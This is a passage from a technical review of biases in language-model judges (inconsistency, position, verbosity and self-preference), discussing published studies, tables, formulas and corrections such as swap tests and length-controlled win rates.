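|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

On MT-Bench, even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) sampled ten ratings per item from each of 12 judges and also found them inconsistent, though those judges rated responses as a whole and without a reference. Neither study covers the newest models.

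Inconsistency matters much more for the score of one explanation than for an average over many. If a fifth of the verdicts are coin tosses, an explanation with 20 claims has four of them, and its precision typically changes by about 0.05 from run to run. Precision over 2,000 claims changes by about 0.005.

Haldar and Hockenmaier recommend taking a majority vote over three runs, which raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points but tripled the compute. The gain is small because the judge repeats most of its mistakes from run to run. Voting raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 69.8% to 72.3%, but would have raised it to roughly 78% if its errors had been independent between runs. Voting removes some noise but leaves most of the error in t and f, which still needs correcting.

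They also warn that turning off the randomness makes judges less accurate. The evidence is weak, since accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than the ordinary variation between runs. The better reason for caution is that a judge with the randomness turned off repeats the same mistakes on every run, so its score looks more certain than it is.

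## Position bias: when order changes the verdict

A judge that compares two explanations has to read one first. If it tends to favor the first one, an explanation can win because of where the researcher put it. Repeating the comparison in the same order and taking a majority vote won't reveal this, because the same explanation has the advantage in every run.

The swap test does reveal it. The judge compares two answers, then compares them again in the opposite order. If the same answer wins both times, the verdict is consistent. If the winner changes, the judge has picked the same slot twice. Two numbers summarize the results:

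Flip rate = (F + S) / N

Directional preference = (F − S) / N

F is the number of pairs in which the first slot wins both times, S is the number in which the second slot does, and N is the total number of pairs. If the judge can declare ties, researchers usually also count a change from a win to a tie as inconsistent.

### Noise or a pull towards one slot

Suppose two equally good systems, X and Y, each answer 100 questions. A noisy judge decides 20 of the pairs on their content and tosses a coin for the other 80. A first-slot judge decides 60 on their content and picks the first answer in the other 40. On average, the results are:

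| | Noisy judge | First-slot judge |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer wins in both orders | 60 | 60 |
| First slot wins both times | 20 | 40 |
| Second slot wins both times | 20 | 0 |
| Flip rate | 40% | 40% |
| Directional preference | 0 | 40% |
| Wins for X if X always comes first | 50 | 70 |
| Verdicts that change if the same order is repeated | 40 | 0 |

The flip rates are the same, but only the judge that favors the first slot gives X an unfair lead. Showing each system first in half of the comparisons removes that lead.

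Flips can come from position bias even when the directional preference is zero. A judge might favor the first slot on essays and the second on code, and the two biases would cancel out. Repeating the comparisons in the same order distinguishes bias from noise, because noise changes those verdicts too and a consistent bias doesn't.

"Flip rate" can also mean the share of repeated verdicts on a pair that differ from the majority, as in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026). That paper ran 50 comparisons for each of 29 pairs, and the flip rate averaged 13.6% for two small OpenAI judges. The order of the answers varied randomly between runs, so this figure may combine noise with position bias. One of the judges, GPT-4o mini, favored the first answer on 21 of the 29 pairs.

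### The first large test

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 hand-written questions spread evenly over eight categories, including writing, math and coding. Each question has a follow-up. For the swap test, GPT-3.5 answered each opening question twice, which gave 80 pairs of very similar answers. Three judges compared each pair in both orders.

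| Judge | Consistent (%) | Favored the first slot (%) | Favored the second slot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8 | 75.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2 | 50.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4 | 65.0 | 30.0 | 5.0 |

Noise alone would have split the inconsistent pairs about evenly, so all three judges strongly favored the first slot. The prompt called the answers "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", and part of Claude-v1's preference was for the name "Assistant A". When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2% and it favored the second slot instead.

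These judges are long out of date, and the test was deliberately hard, with answers that even people sometimes couldn't tell apart. GPT-4 was much more consistent when the answers came from models of different quality. It was consistent on 73.8% of pairs when GPT-3.5 faced Vicuna-13B, and on 98.8% when it faced the much weaker LLaMA-13B. Consistency also varied by subject, at 86% on math and coding but only 36% on the humanities.

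Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5% but barely changed its agreement with human votes, so a more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate. The same examples moved GPT-3.5's preference from the first position to the second.

### Fifteen judges and the quality gap

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, repeated the test with 15 judges on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. They also ran some comparisons three times in the same order, which let them separate position bias from noise. The table shows five of the judges.

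| Judge | Same verdict when repeated, MT-Bench (%) | Consistent after swapping, MT-Bench (%) | Consistent after swapping, DevBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97 | 82 | 83 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96 | 82 | 76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96 | 80 | 89 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 76 | 80 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 89 | 57 | 23 |

GPT-4o almost never changed its verdict when the order stayed the same, but it was inconsistent on 24% of MT-Bench pairs after the order was swapped, which noise can't explain. The direction of the bias also varied by task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had practically no preference on MT-Bench but clearly favored the answer shown second on DevBench, so a judge that passes a position-bias test on one kind of text needs to be tested again on another.

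Judges were less consistent when they had more candidates to compare. When picking the best of three answers, GPT-4o was consistent on 68% of the lists and GPT-3.5 on 34%. Answer length had little effect on consistency.

The quality gap between the answers mattered much more. Shi and colleagues measured this gap as the distance between a system's win rate and 50%, and found that consistency rose as the gap grew. Some of this relationship comes from the measure itself, because an inconsistent pair counts as half a win for each system. If a judge is consistent on only 60% of pairs, the win rate must be between 20% and 80%, so the gap can't exceed 30 points. The LLaMA-13B result from MT-Bench covers only one pair of models, but it is better evidence because LLaMA-13B was known to be weak.

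### Is the problem solved?

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges* (the same title as the earlier paper), concludes that position bias is now negligible. The study compared nine ways of running a judge, including a bare prompt, a scoring rubric, step-by-step reasoning, a vote over several runs, and judging in both orders. It tested five judges on 400 MT-Bench comparisons with human votes, 375 specially written pairs that each isolate one bias, and 200 comparisons from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal.

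The evidence on position bias comes from 50 pairs of identical answers. The share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second was never above 0.04. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that their judges always declared a tie between identical answers, even though one of them, Claude-v1, gave the same verdict in both orders for less than a quarter of pairs that were merely similar. A judge can easily detect two copies of the same text, so this test can't show whether order affects its verdict on different answers of similar quality.

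The rest of Soumik's results suggest that order still matters. Under the study's swap rule, the judge sees both orders, and if its two verdicts disagree, the result counts as a tie. The table shows how often each judge's verdict matched the correct label. "Combined" adds a rubric and step-by-step reasoning to the swap.

| Judge | MT-Bench, one order (%) | MT-Bench, swap (%) | MT-Bench, combined (%) | LLMBar, one order (%) | LLMBar, swap (%) |
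|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 |

Swapping helped slightly on MT-Bench, where people sometimes voted for a tie. It hurt on LLMBar, where one answer is always better, so a tie is always wrong. The size of the loss gives a rough estimate of how often order changed the verdict. If judging in a single order gets about half of the inconsistent pairs right, GPT-4o's loss of 11.1 points implies that its verdict changed with order on around 22% of pairs. The same calculation gives about 15% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

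Soumik calls this "position sensitivity" and separates it from position bias, the same distinction as between flip rate and directional preference. The distinction is fair, but a judge with no overall preference can still give the wrong verdict on a particular pair. The loss on LLMBar also comes from the tie rule, not from asking the judge twice. Giving each answer half a win when the verdicts disagree would cancel a steady preference for one slot without scoring every such pair as wrong.

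With a better prompt, the judge's verdicts disagree less often when the order is swapped. With the plain swap, 32.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts ended as ties, compared with 12.5% for the combined method.

Other recent judges still strongly favor one position. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), every judge's accuracy differed by more than 10 percentage points depending on whether the better answer came first or second. The worst, a Mistral model, was right 96.7% of the time when the better answer came first and 26.5% when it came second.

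### Why clear-cut pairs rarely flip

Zhang also ran a small swap test in which a holistic judge chose between the two predictions for each question. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict on one of 25 ASQA pairs and on none of the pairs from TruthfulQA or QAMPARI. GPT-4.1 never changed its verdict.

A simple model explains why order changes some verdicts and not others. Suppose a judge adds a bonus of 0.5 to the score of whichever answer comes first. If the answers score 8 and 6 before the bonus, the better one wins in either order. If they score 8 and 7.8, whichever comes first wins. The bonus changes the verdict only when the gap between the scores is smaller than the bonus. In Zhang's pairs, one prediction is an exact copy of the reference and the other is false or half missing, so the gap is about as large as it can be.

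The samples are also small. A judge with a true flip rate of 11% would show no flips in 25 pairs one time in twenty. Zhang's test contains no pairs in which both explanations get most of the facts right, and those are much harder to choose between.

### Claims judged in one list

Pointwise claim checking avoids the bias described so far because the judge checks a claim against a reference instead of comparing rival answers. But the order of the material in the prompt can still affect the verdict.

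Position bias can arise when a judge checks many claims in one call, which is done to save money. Checking 20 claims against a 2,000-token reference means sending 40,000 tokens of reference text in separate calls, but only 2,000 in a single call. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tested this with lists of yes-or-no criteria for an answer. Judging all the criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, output "true" more often, especially for criteria in the first half or middle of the list. The larger GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

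*Judged in Company* (2026) cites a study by Hida and colleagues in which 1% to 27% of screening decisions changed when a model made them in batches of 20 instead of one at a time. The changes didn't always show up in the overall averages.

The order in which a prompt lists the qualities to be rated also matters. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight judges rate stories and summaries on several qualities in one prompt, and varied their order. The order had a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and quality. The largest change in an average rating was 0.80 on a five-point scale.

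These studies used quality criteria and screening decisions. None reordered a list of atomic claims that a judge checked against a reference, so the size of the effect there is unknown. It could matter because claims usually stay in the order they appear in the text. A judge that is lenient early in the list would then accept mistakes in the opening sentences more often than mistakes at the end. Researchers who correct a score with t and f should also estimate both from batches of the same size.

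### Evidence in the middle of a long reference

The sentence that supports a claim may be anywhere in the reference. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, tested whether its location matters. They put the evidence about each claim at 11 depths in texts of about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, filled the rest with an unrelated article about llamas, and asked five open models whether the evidence supported or refuted the claim.

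Accuracy was generally highest when the evidence was at the very start or end. The table shows the lowest accuracy at any text length for two of the models on FEVEROUS, a set of claims with evidence from Wikipedia.

| Model | No evidence | Evidence alone | Evidence at the start | Evidence in the middle | Evidence at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
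| Qwen3 32B | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

When the evidence was in the middle, the smaller model was less accurate than with no evidence and barely better than guessing. The larger model's accuracy varied much less, though it still fell in some positions.

Stronger models may be less sensitive to where a fact appears. In *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, McKinnon (2025) hid 26 facts in a text close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's maximum input length, and the model retrieved all of them wherever they were. But looking up a stated fact is easier than deciding whether a claim follows from several sentences, and neither experiment used a reference full of similar, distracting facts. Retrieving a few relevant passages for each claim, as FActScore does, keeps the text short and avoids most of the problem if the search finds the right passages.

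### The order of the verdict options

A prompt also has to list the possible verdicts in some order. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of this order by having judges rate one text at a time from 1 to 5, with the options rearranged so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge unaffected by the order would pick each position 20% of the time. On SummEval's summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first option more often than the last (27.8% versus 16.8%), and GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

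Claim checking usually has two or three options. With two options, the most biased judge in Xu and colleagues' tests (again Gemma 3 27B) picked the option in one position about 59% of the time instead of 50%. With three, all six judges had a fairly small bias. The options were quality ratings, though, not verdicts such as "supported", "contradicted" and "unsupported", which may be easier for a judge to tell apart than neighboring points on a scale.

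Telling the judges to ignore the order had almost no effect. Describing an example at each end of the scale reduced the bias by about a third. Averaging over different orders worked better. Averaging over three orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that averaging over ten gave, while running the same order ten times gave only 8% of it.

For claim checking, a researcher who already has a human-labelled sample can easily test for both effects by running the judge on it again with the claims in reverse order, and once more with the verdict options in reverse order. If t or f changes by more than it does between identical runs, the order is affecting the score.

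## Verbosity bias: when length changes the score

Verbosity bias is a judge's preference for longer explanations even when the extra words add nothing. A judge may be right to prefer the longer of two explanations, because it may name a cause that the shorter one leaves out. Counting how often the longer one wins therefore can't separate verbosity bias from a preference for useful detail.

Researchers separate the two by padding a text without adding information, cutting a complete text short, or estimating statistically what the verdict would have been if both texts had been equally long.

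### Padding and truncation tests

In the best-known padding test, Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding anything, then put the reworded copy before the original, so a five-item list became ten items with the same content. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers, and GPT-4 failed on two.

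A judge that always picks the shorter text would pass this test perfectly, but it would fail on truncation pairs, where the longer text is more complete. The two tests are informative only together, because a judge that always picks the longer text would pass the truncation test.

Soumik tested the five judges from the position-bias tests on both padding and truncation pairs. For the padding pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. For the truncation pairs, Soumik cut 25 full answers from about 485 words to 182. The padding score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer text minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

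| Judge | Padding score, bare prompt | Padding score, step by step | Padding score, combined method | Complete answer preferred, bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

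With the bare prompt, three judges clearly favored padding. Soumik concludes that Claude prefers concise text, but −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which may well be chance. Llama had the strongest preference for longer text but was also the worst at recognising the complete answer, so length alone can't explain its choices.

More elaborate prompts mostly made the bias worse. The combined method gave Claude its best agreement with human votes on MT-Bench but moved its padding score from −0.12 to +0.14. The human voters may have liked longer answers too.

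In 16 of the 50 padding pairs, Gemini's "expansion" was shorter than the original. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, so a judge that preferred the unpadded original was counted as favoring padding.

### Has the bias disappeared?

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) reach a much more reassuring conclusion in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, including models released in early 2026, and correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict. No correlation was above 0.011. The 21 judges included all five of Soumik's, among them Llama 3.3 70B, which had a padding score of +0.44 but a correlation of 0.001.

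These correlations look too small. With 2,391 comparisons, each judged in both orders, chance would typically produce a correlation of 0.01 to 0.02 even if length had no influence. One possible cause is that the calculation swaps the answers between the two orders but not their lengths, which would cancel out a real preference. Even a correct correlation near zero wouldn't rule out verbosity bias, because the answers also differ in quality. Norman and colleagues caution that they used one prompt and one way of measuring length bias.

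Pairs with a known right answer allow a better check. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as the judge's accuracy when the longer answer is right minus its accuracy when the shorter one is right. A judge that picks the right answer in 90% of pairs where it is longer and 60% of pairs where it is shorter has a bias of 0.30.

The same paper separates length from informativeness, since a longer answer can contain more information and still be wrong. Its judges compared pairs of answers about images. When the more informative answer was the wrong one in 32% of pairs, the judges got more than 65% right. Their accuracy fell to slightly above chance when it was the wrong one in half the pairs. A judge can therefore do well on a benchmark by rewarding detail if the benchmark's detailed answers are usually correct.

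In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), three judges and 151 people rated how verbose the answers of 25 models were. The judges' average ratings of the models correlated with word count at 0.87, while the human ratings correlated at only 0.44. Contreras interprets this as a sign of verbosity bias.

That seems too strong. The human ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, and noise lowers any correlation. The standard correction divides the human correlation of 0.44 by the square root of the reliability, 0.56, which raises it to 0.79, close to the judges' 0.87. The raters were also scoring how verbose a text was, and a judge can rate a text as verbose without scoring it highly for quality.

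### Holding length fixed

Statistical correction works on existing verdicts, so nobody has to write padded texts. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrects verdicts from AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. The benchmark's designers at first did not correct for length, because people in their data also tended to prefer longer answers. Developers could therefore raise a model's win rate just by making its answers wordier.

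The correction fits this formula to the verdicts:

P(model wins) = σ(q + φ · tanh(d / s) + t), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here q is the overall difference between the two models, d is the difference in length between their answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict, and t adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. The tanh function levels off, so extra words matter less as the length difference grows. Setting d to 0 removes the length term, and averaging the result over all instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

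Suppose q is −0.4, φ is 1, t is 0, and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the judge prefers the model with probability σ(0.36), or 59%. At equal length, the probability is σ(−0.4), or 40%, so the model's apparent advantage came from its longer answers.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking the same models for concise or detailed answers. The baseline was GPT-4 Turbo with its standard prompt.

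| Model | Win rate (%): concise / standard / detailed | Length-controlled (%): concise / standard / detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 50.0 / 64.3 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 15.7 / 24.4 | 18.2 / 25.3 / 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 18.3 / 24.6 | 23.0 / 23.7 / 23.2 |

Across six models, the typical variation between the three prompts fell from 25% to 10% of the score. An older GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places in the ranking. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the increase just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

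The correction can be gamed by shortening answers. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about equally long. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness, which raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

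A more basic objection is that length control also removes credit for useful content. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work that split win rates into a part independent of length and a part due to the amount of information, and found that longer answers won mainly because they contained more information. An explanation that names three real causes needs more words than one that names a single cause, so correcting for length would remove some of its advantage.

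### Longer texts under claim-level scoring

Claim-level scoring handles the repeated list better than a holistic judge does. If four of the five items are correct, precision is 4/5 before the repetition and 8/10 after it, and recall doesn't change because each reference claim counts only once. Repeating only correct claims would still inflate precision.

But length affects precision and recall even if the judge makes no mistakes. When Zhao and colleagues raised the length they requested from GPT-4o from about 100 to 500 words, precision fell from 94.5% to 90.5% on biographies and from 98.1% to 96.9% on descriptions of other subjects. They call this "length bias", but it comes from the model that writes the text.

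Early errors didn't lead to more errors later. When Zhao and colleagues falsified the first sentence of each biography, for example by changing Harrison Ford's birth date, the precision of the remaining sentences was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% when the first sentence was true. Precision fell more when the model kept writing about one subject than when it moved between several. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model runs out of facts it recalls reliably and continues with less reliable ones.

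A 500-word biography is four points less precise than a 100-word one, but it contains 4.8 times as many correct facts if the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words. Any score that includes recall will therefore usually favor the longer text, which is often the right result.

### How padding raises F1

Suppose a reference explanation makes ten claims about why a model refuses medical questions. Four are about the cause, and six are background any reader already knows, such as that the model is a language model and that people type questions to it. A short explanation makes four claims, three of which match the reference's claims about the cause. A padded version adds four of the background claims and four vague remarks that the reference doesn't support.

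| | Short | Padded |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in the explanation | 4 | 12 |
| Claims that match the reference | 3 | 7 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Recall | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Recall of the four claims about the cause | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The padded version gains 0.21 in F1, although its reader learns nothing more about the cause and has to read three times as many claims.

F1 rewards this because its threshold for adding a claim is low. If each supported claim matches exactly one reference claim, the formula simplifies to:

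F1 = 2S / (N + M)

S is the number of matches, N the number of claims in the prediction and M the number in the reference. Adding a claim raises the expected F1 whenever its chance of matching a new reference claim is above S / (N + M), which is half the current F1. For the short explanation, this threshold is 21%, so a system could raise its score by adding guesses that are wrong three times out of four. Guessing helps more when the original explanation is worse.

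### Long and short image captions

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* measured the precision of captions from 14 models in two ways. Qwen3.5-4B ranked last by word overlap and first by a claim-level judge. Across the 14 models, caption length had a correlation of 0.94 with the word-based error rate, so word overlap was mostly measuring length.

The study also compares two models that differ only in their training data. DatologyAI, the company that ran the study, selected the data for the concise model, so it had an interest in the result.

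| | Concise model | Wordy model |
|---|---|---|
| Characters per caption | 993 | 2,449 |
| Precision (claim-level judge) | 0.833 | 0.815 |
| Recall (separate test) | 0.630 | 0.624 |
| Unsupported mentions per caption | 1.98 | 2.45 |
| Unsupported mentions per 1,000 characters | 1.99 | 1.00 |

The wordy model's captions were about two and a half times as long as the concise model's but covered no more of what they should have mentioned. The precision figures and error counts imply about 12 checkable claims in a concise caption and 13 in a wordy one, so most of the extra text was padding.

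The concise model makes fewer errors than the wordy one, which the study attributes to brevity. But the study's own figures show twice as many unsupported mentions per character in the concise captions, which contradicts its claim that the two models' accuracy per character is essentially the same. The models are similar per claim. The wordy model looks better per character only because padding spreads its errors over more text.

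Qwen's long captions did cover more of the listed objects on the recall test, 80.5% compared with 73.8% for a concise model of similar size. Qwen also had the highest average precision, but only 93.2% of its captions had a precision of at least 0.7, compared with 96.4% for the concise model. A user who needs every caption to be acceptable might reasonably choose the concise model.

### Limiting or reporting length

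A length limit is the simplest remedy. It restricts how much a system can gain by guessing, and it works best when the system knows the limit before it writes, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. But a system can still pad its explanation up to the limit, and a complicated event may need more words than a simple one. Scoring each system at two or three lengths would show whether its lead depends on the limit.

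A length cap also brings systems' answers into a common range of lengths, which statistical control for length requires. In the image study's wider tests, only 2.2% of Qwen3.5-4B's answers fell within the middle 80% of the concise model's answer lengths. With so little overlap, a regression would have had to extrapolate Qwen's performance on short answers.

Counting claims per word detects filler that contains no claims. Qwen's captions had 3.4 claims per 1,000 characters, and those of InternVL3.5-4B, a terser model, had 17.7. The count should include only distinct claims that match the reference, or a system can raise it with short trivial statements. Even then, the measure favors clipped prose over a readable explanation, so it is better as a warning than as part of the score. Errors per word should not be used, because adding filler lowers the rate.

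Reporting precision and recall separately is the most useful of these remedies. In the example above, F1 hides the drop in precision from 0.75 to 0.58, but separate figures show it. Plain recall still rewards the background claims unless they carry low importance weights. The average word count belongs in the same table.

Researchers can also run a padding test on their own scoring system by rewording and lengthening a sample of explanations without adding facts, then scoring both versions. Recall should stay the same, and so should precision if the padding repeats every claim equally often. If either score changes by more than it does between identical runs, length is affecting the splitter or the judge.

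## Self-preference bias: when the judge wrote the text

Researchers who compare explanations from several models often use one of those models as the judge. The judge may then prefer its own explanations, but those may also be the best ones. Self-preference bias is only the part of this preference that quality doesn't justify, so measuring it requires an independent estimate of quality.

### Do models recognize their own writing?

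*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models favor their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarized 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then received its own summary alongside one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, it had to choose the better summary and identify its own.

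This experiment had no human ratings of quality, but the models' confidence scores still show self-preference. If two unbiased models each compare their own summaries with the other's, their average confidences in their own summaries should add up to 1. The sum was above 1 for every pair of models, so at least one model in each pair overrated itself.

GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. The better a model became at recognizing its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear.

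That doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. In both tests the model chooses one of two summaries, so a model trained to pick its own may keep doing so when the question changes. Panickssery and colleagues also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or counting vowels, and these models showed the same relationship between recognition and preference. The relationship is therefore less likely to be a quirk of the recognition training, but something more general, such as how confidently a model chooses, could still drive both scores.

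On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labeled with their own name, even when the author labels were swapped. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or for Llama 2.

### Perplexity and familiar text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, added human votes. They had eight models judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and measured bias as a difference between two rates:

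Bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people picked it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people picked that one)

A judge that agrees with people equally often in both cases has a bias of 0. GPT-4 had the largest bias, at 0.52, while three weaker models underrated their own answers.

Wataoka and colleagues suspected that judges simply like familiar text. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a particular model. The model assigns a probability p to each of the text's n tokens, given the tokens before it:

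Perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p)

Perplexity is 4 if every token has a probability of 1/4, and 20 if every token has a probability of 1/20. Models write by choosing likely tokens, so a model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model.

Most of the judges favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and this preference was about as strong for answers the judge hadn't written as for its own. If low perplexity explains the bias, a judge would also favor answers from another model that writes the way it does. The main gap in the evidence is that Wataoka and colleagues couldn't get perplexities from GPT-4, the model with the largest bias.

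### Tasks with a right answer

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, avoided the problem of estimating quality by using math problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Two measures use only the pairs in which exactly one answer is right:

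Deserved share = times the judge picked its own answer and was right / times it picked its own answer

Harmful self-preference = times the judge picked its own wrong answer / times its own answer was wrong

On the math problems, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, that answer was right 97% of the time, but it also chose its own answer in 86% of the pairs where that answer was wrong. Both figures can hold because its answer was seldom wrong. Suppose its answer is right in 96 of 100 pairs. If it chooses its own answer in all 96 and in 86% of the other four, that answer is right in about 97% of the pairs where it chooses it.

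Stronger models generally judged more accurately, but they were also more likely to stand by their wrong answers. A strong model judging its own explanations is therefore especially likely to miss the few mistakes it made.

### Independent judges as the baseline

Open-ended answers have no answer key. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used a majority of three other models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, as "gold" judges. None of them came from the families under test. The resulting DBG score is:

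DBG = win rate the judge gives its own answers − win rate the gold judges give them

The DBG score is the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ), where δ is how much better the judge's answer is than the other one, b is the judge's bias, and σ turns a number into a probability. A bias of 0.5 adds 12 percentage points when the answers are equally good (δ = 0) but only 2 when the judge's answer is far better (δ = 3). DBG scores from contests of different difficulty are therefore hard to compare.

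In one comparison on AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B, while the gold judges gave them 54.5%. The DBG score is the difference, −2.2 points, so it doesn't show the slight favoritism that the 52.3% alone would suggest.

Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased. Qwen2.5-0.5B had a DBG score of 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B had 2.1. But a model that chose at random would pick its own answer half the time. If its answers deserved to win only 8% of the comparisons, its DBG score would be 42 points (50 minus 8) without any self-preference. The small model's high score could mostly reflect poor judging, so it doesn't contradict the finding that strong models favor their own answers in the rare cases where those answers are wrong.

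The gold judges are also imperfect. In a check of 100 comparisons, they gave one model a win rate of 66%, close to the 63% people gave it, but they agreed with people on only 74 of the individual verdicts. They are therefore better suited to estimating an average win rate than to deciding a single comparison.

### The same verdicts under different measures

Wataoka and colleagues published GPT-4's verdicts on 2,238 pairs that included one of its own answers:

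| | GPT-4 picked its own answer | GPT-4 picked the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| People picked GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 |
| People picked the other answer | 160 | 118 |

The naive measure is the share of pairs in which GPT-4 picked its own text. The other measures adjust for quality, using the human votes as the standard.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naive self-preference | (1,852 + 160) / 2,238 | 89.9% |
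| Win rate according to people | (1,852 + 108) / 2,238 | 87.6% |
| Difference in win rates, as in DBG | 89.9 − 87.6 | 2.3 points |
| Deserved share | 1,852 / (1,852 + 160) | 92.0% |
| Harmful self-preference | 160 / (160 + 118) | 57.6% |
| Wataoka and colleagues' bias | 0.945 − 0.424 | 0.52 |

GPT-4's naive win rate of 89.9% is only 2.3 points too high, because the judge's 108 errors against GPT-4 largely offset its 160 errors in GPT-4's favor. But when people preferred another model's answer, the judge still chose GPT-4's 58% of the time.

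Errors in the human votes can make a perfect judge look biased. Suppose GPT-4's answer is truly better in 95% of pairs and people vote for the wrong answer 10% of the time. They would pick GPT-4 in 86% of pairs, which is close to the real figure. In about two thirds of the 14% where they pick the other answer, GPT-4's was actually better. A judge that was always right would have a bias of 0.67 by Wataoka and colleagues' formula, and its win rate for GPT-4 would look 9 points too high. The 0.52 is therefore weak evidence of favoritism by itself.

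*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, reduces this problem with a second comparison. It measures how much more a judge favors a model from its own family than people do, then subtracts the same figure for six unrelated judges. The difference was still positive for most judge-model pairs and most of the qualities rated.

### How much bias is left after a control?

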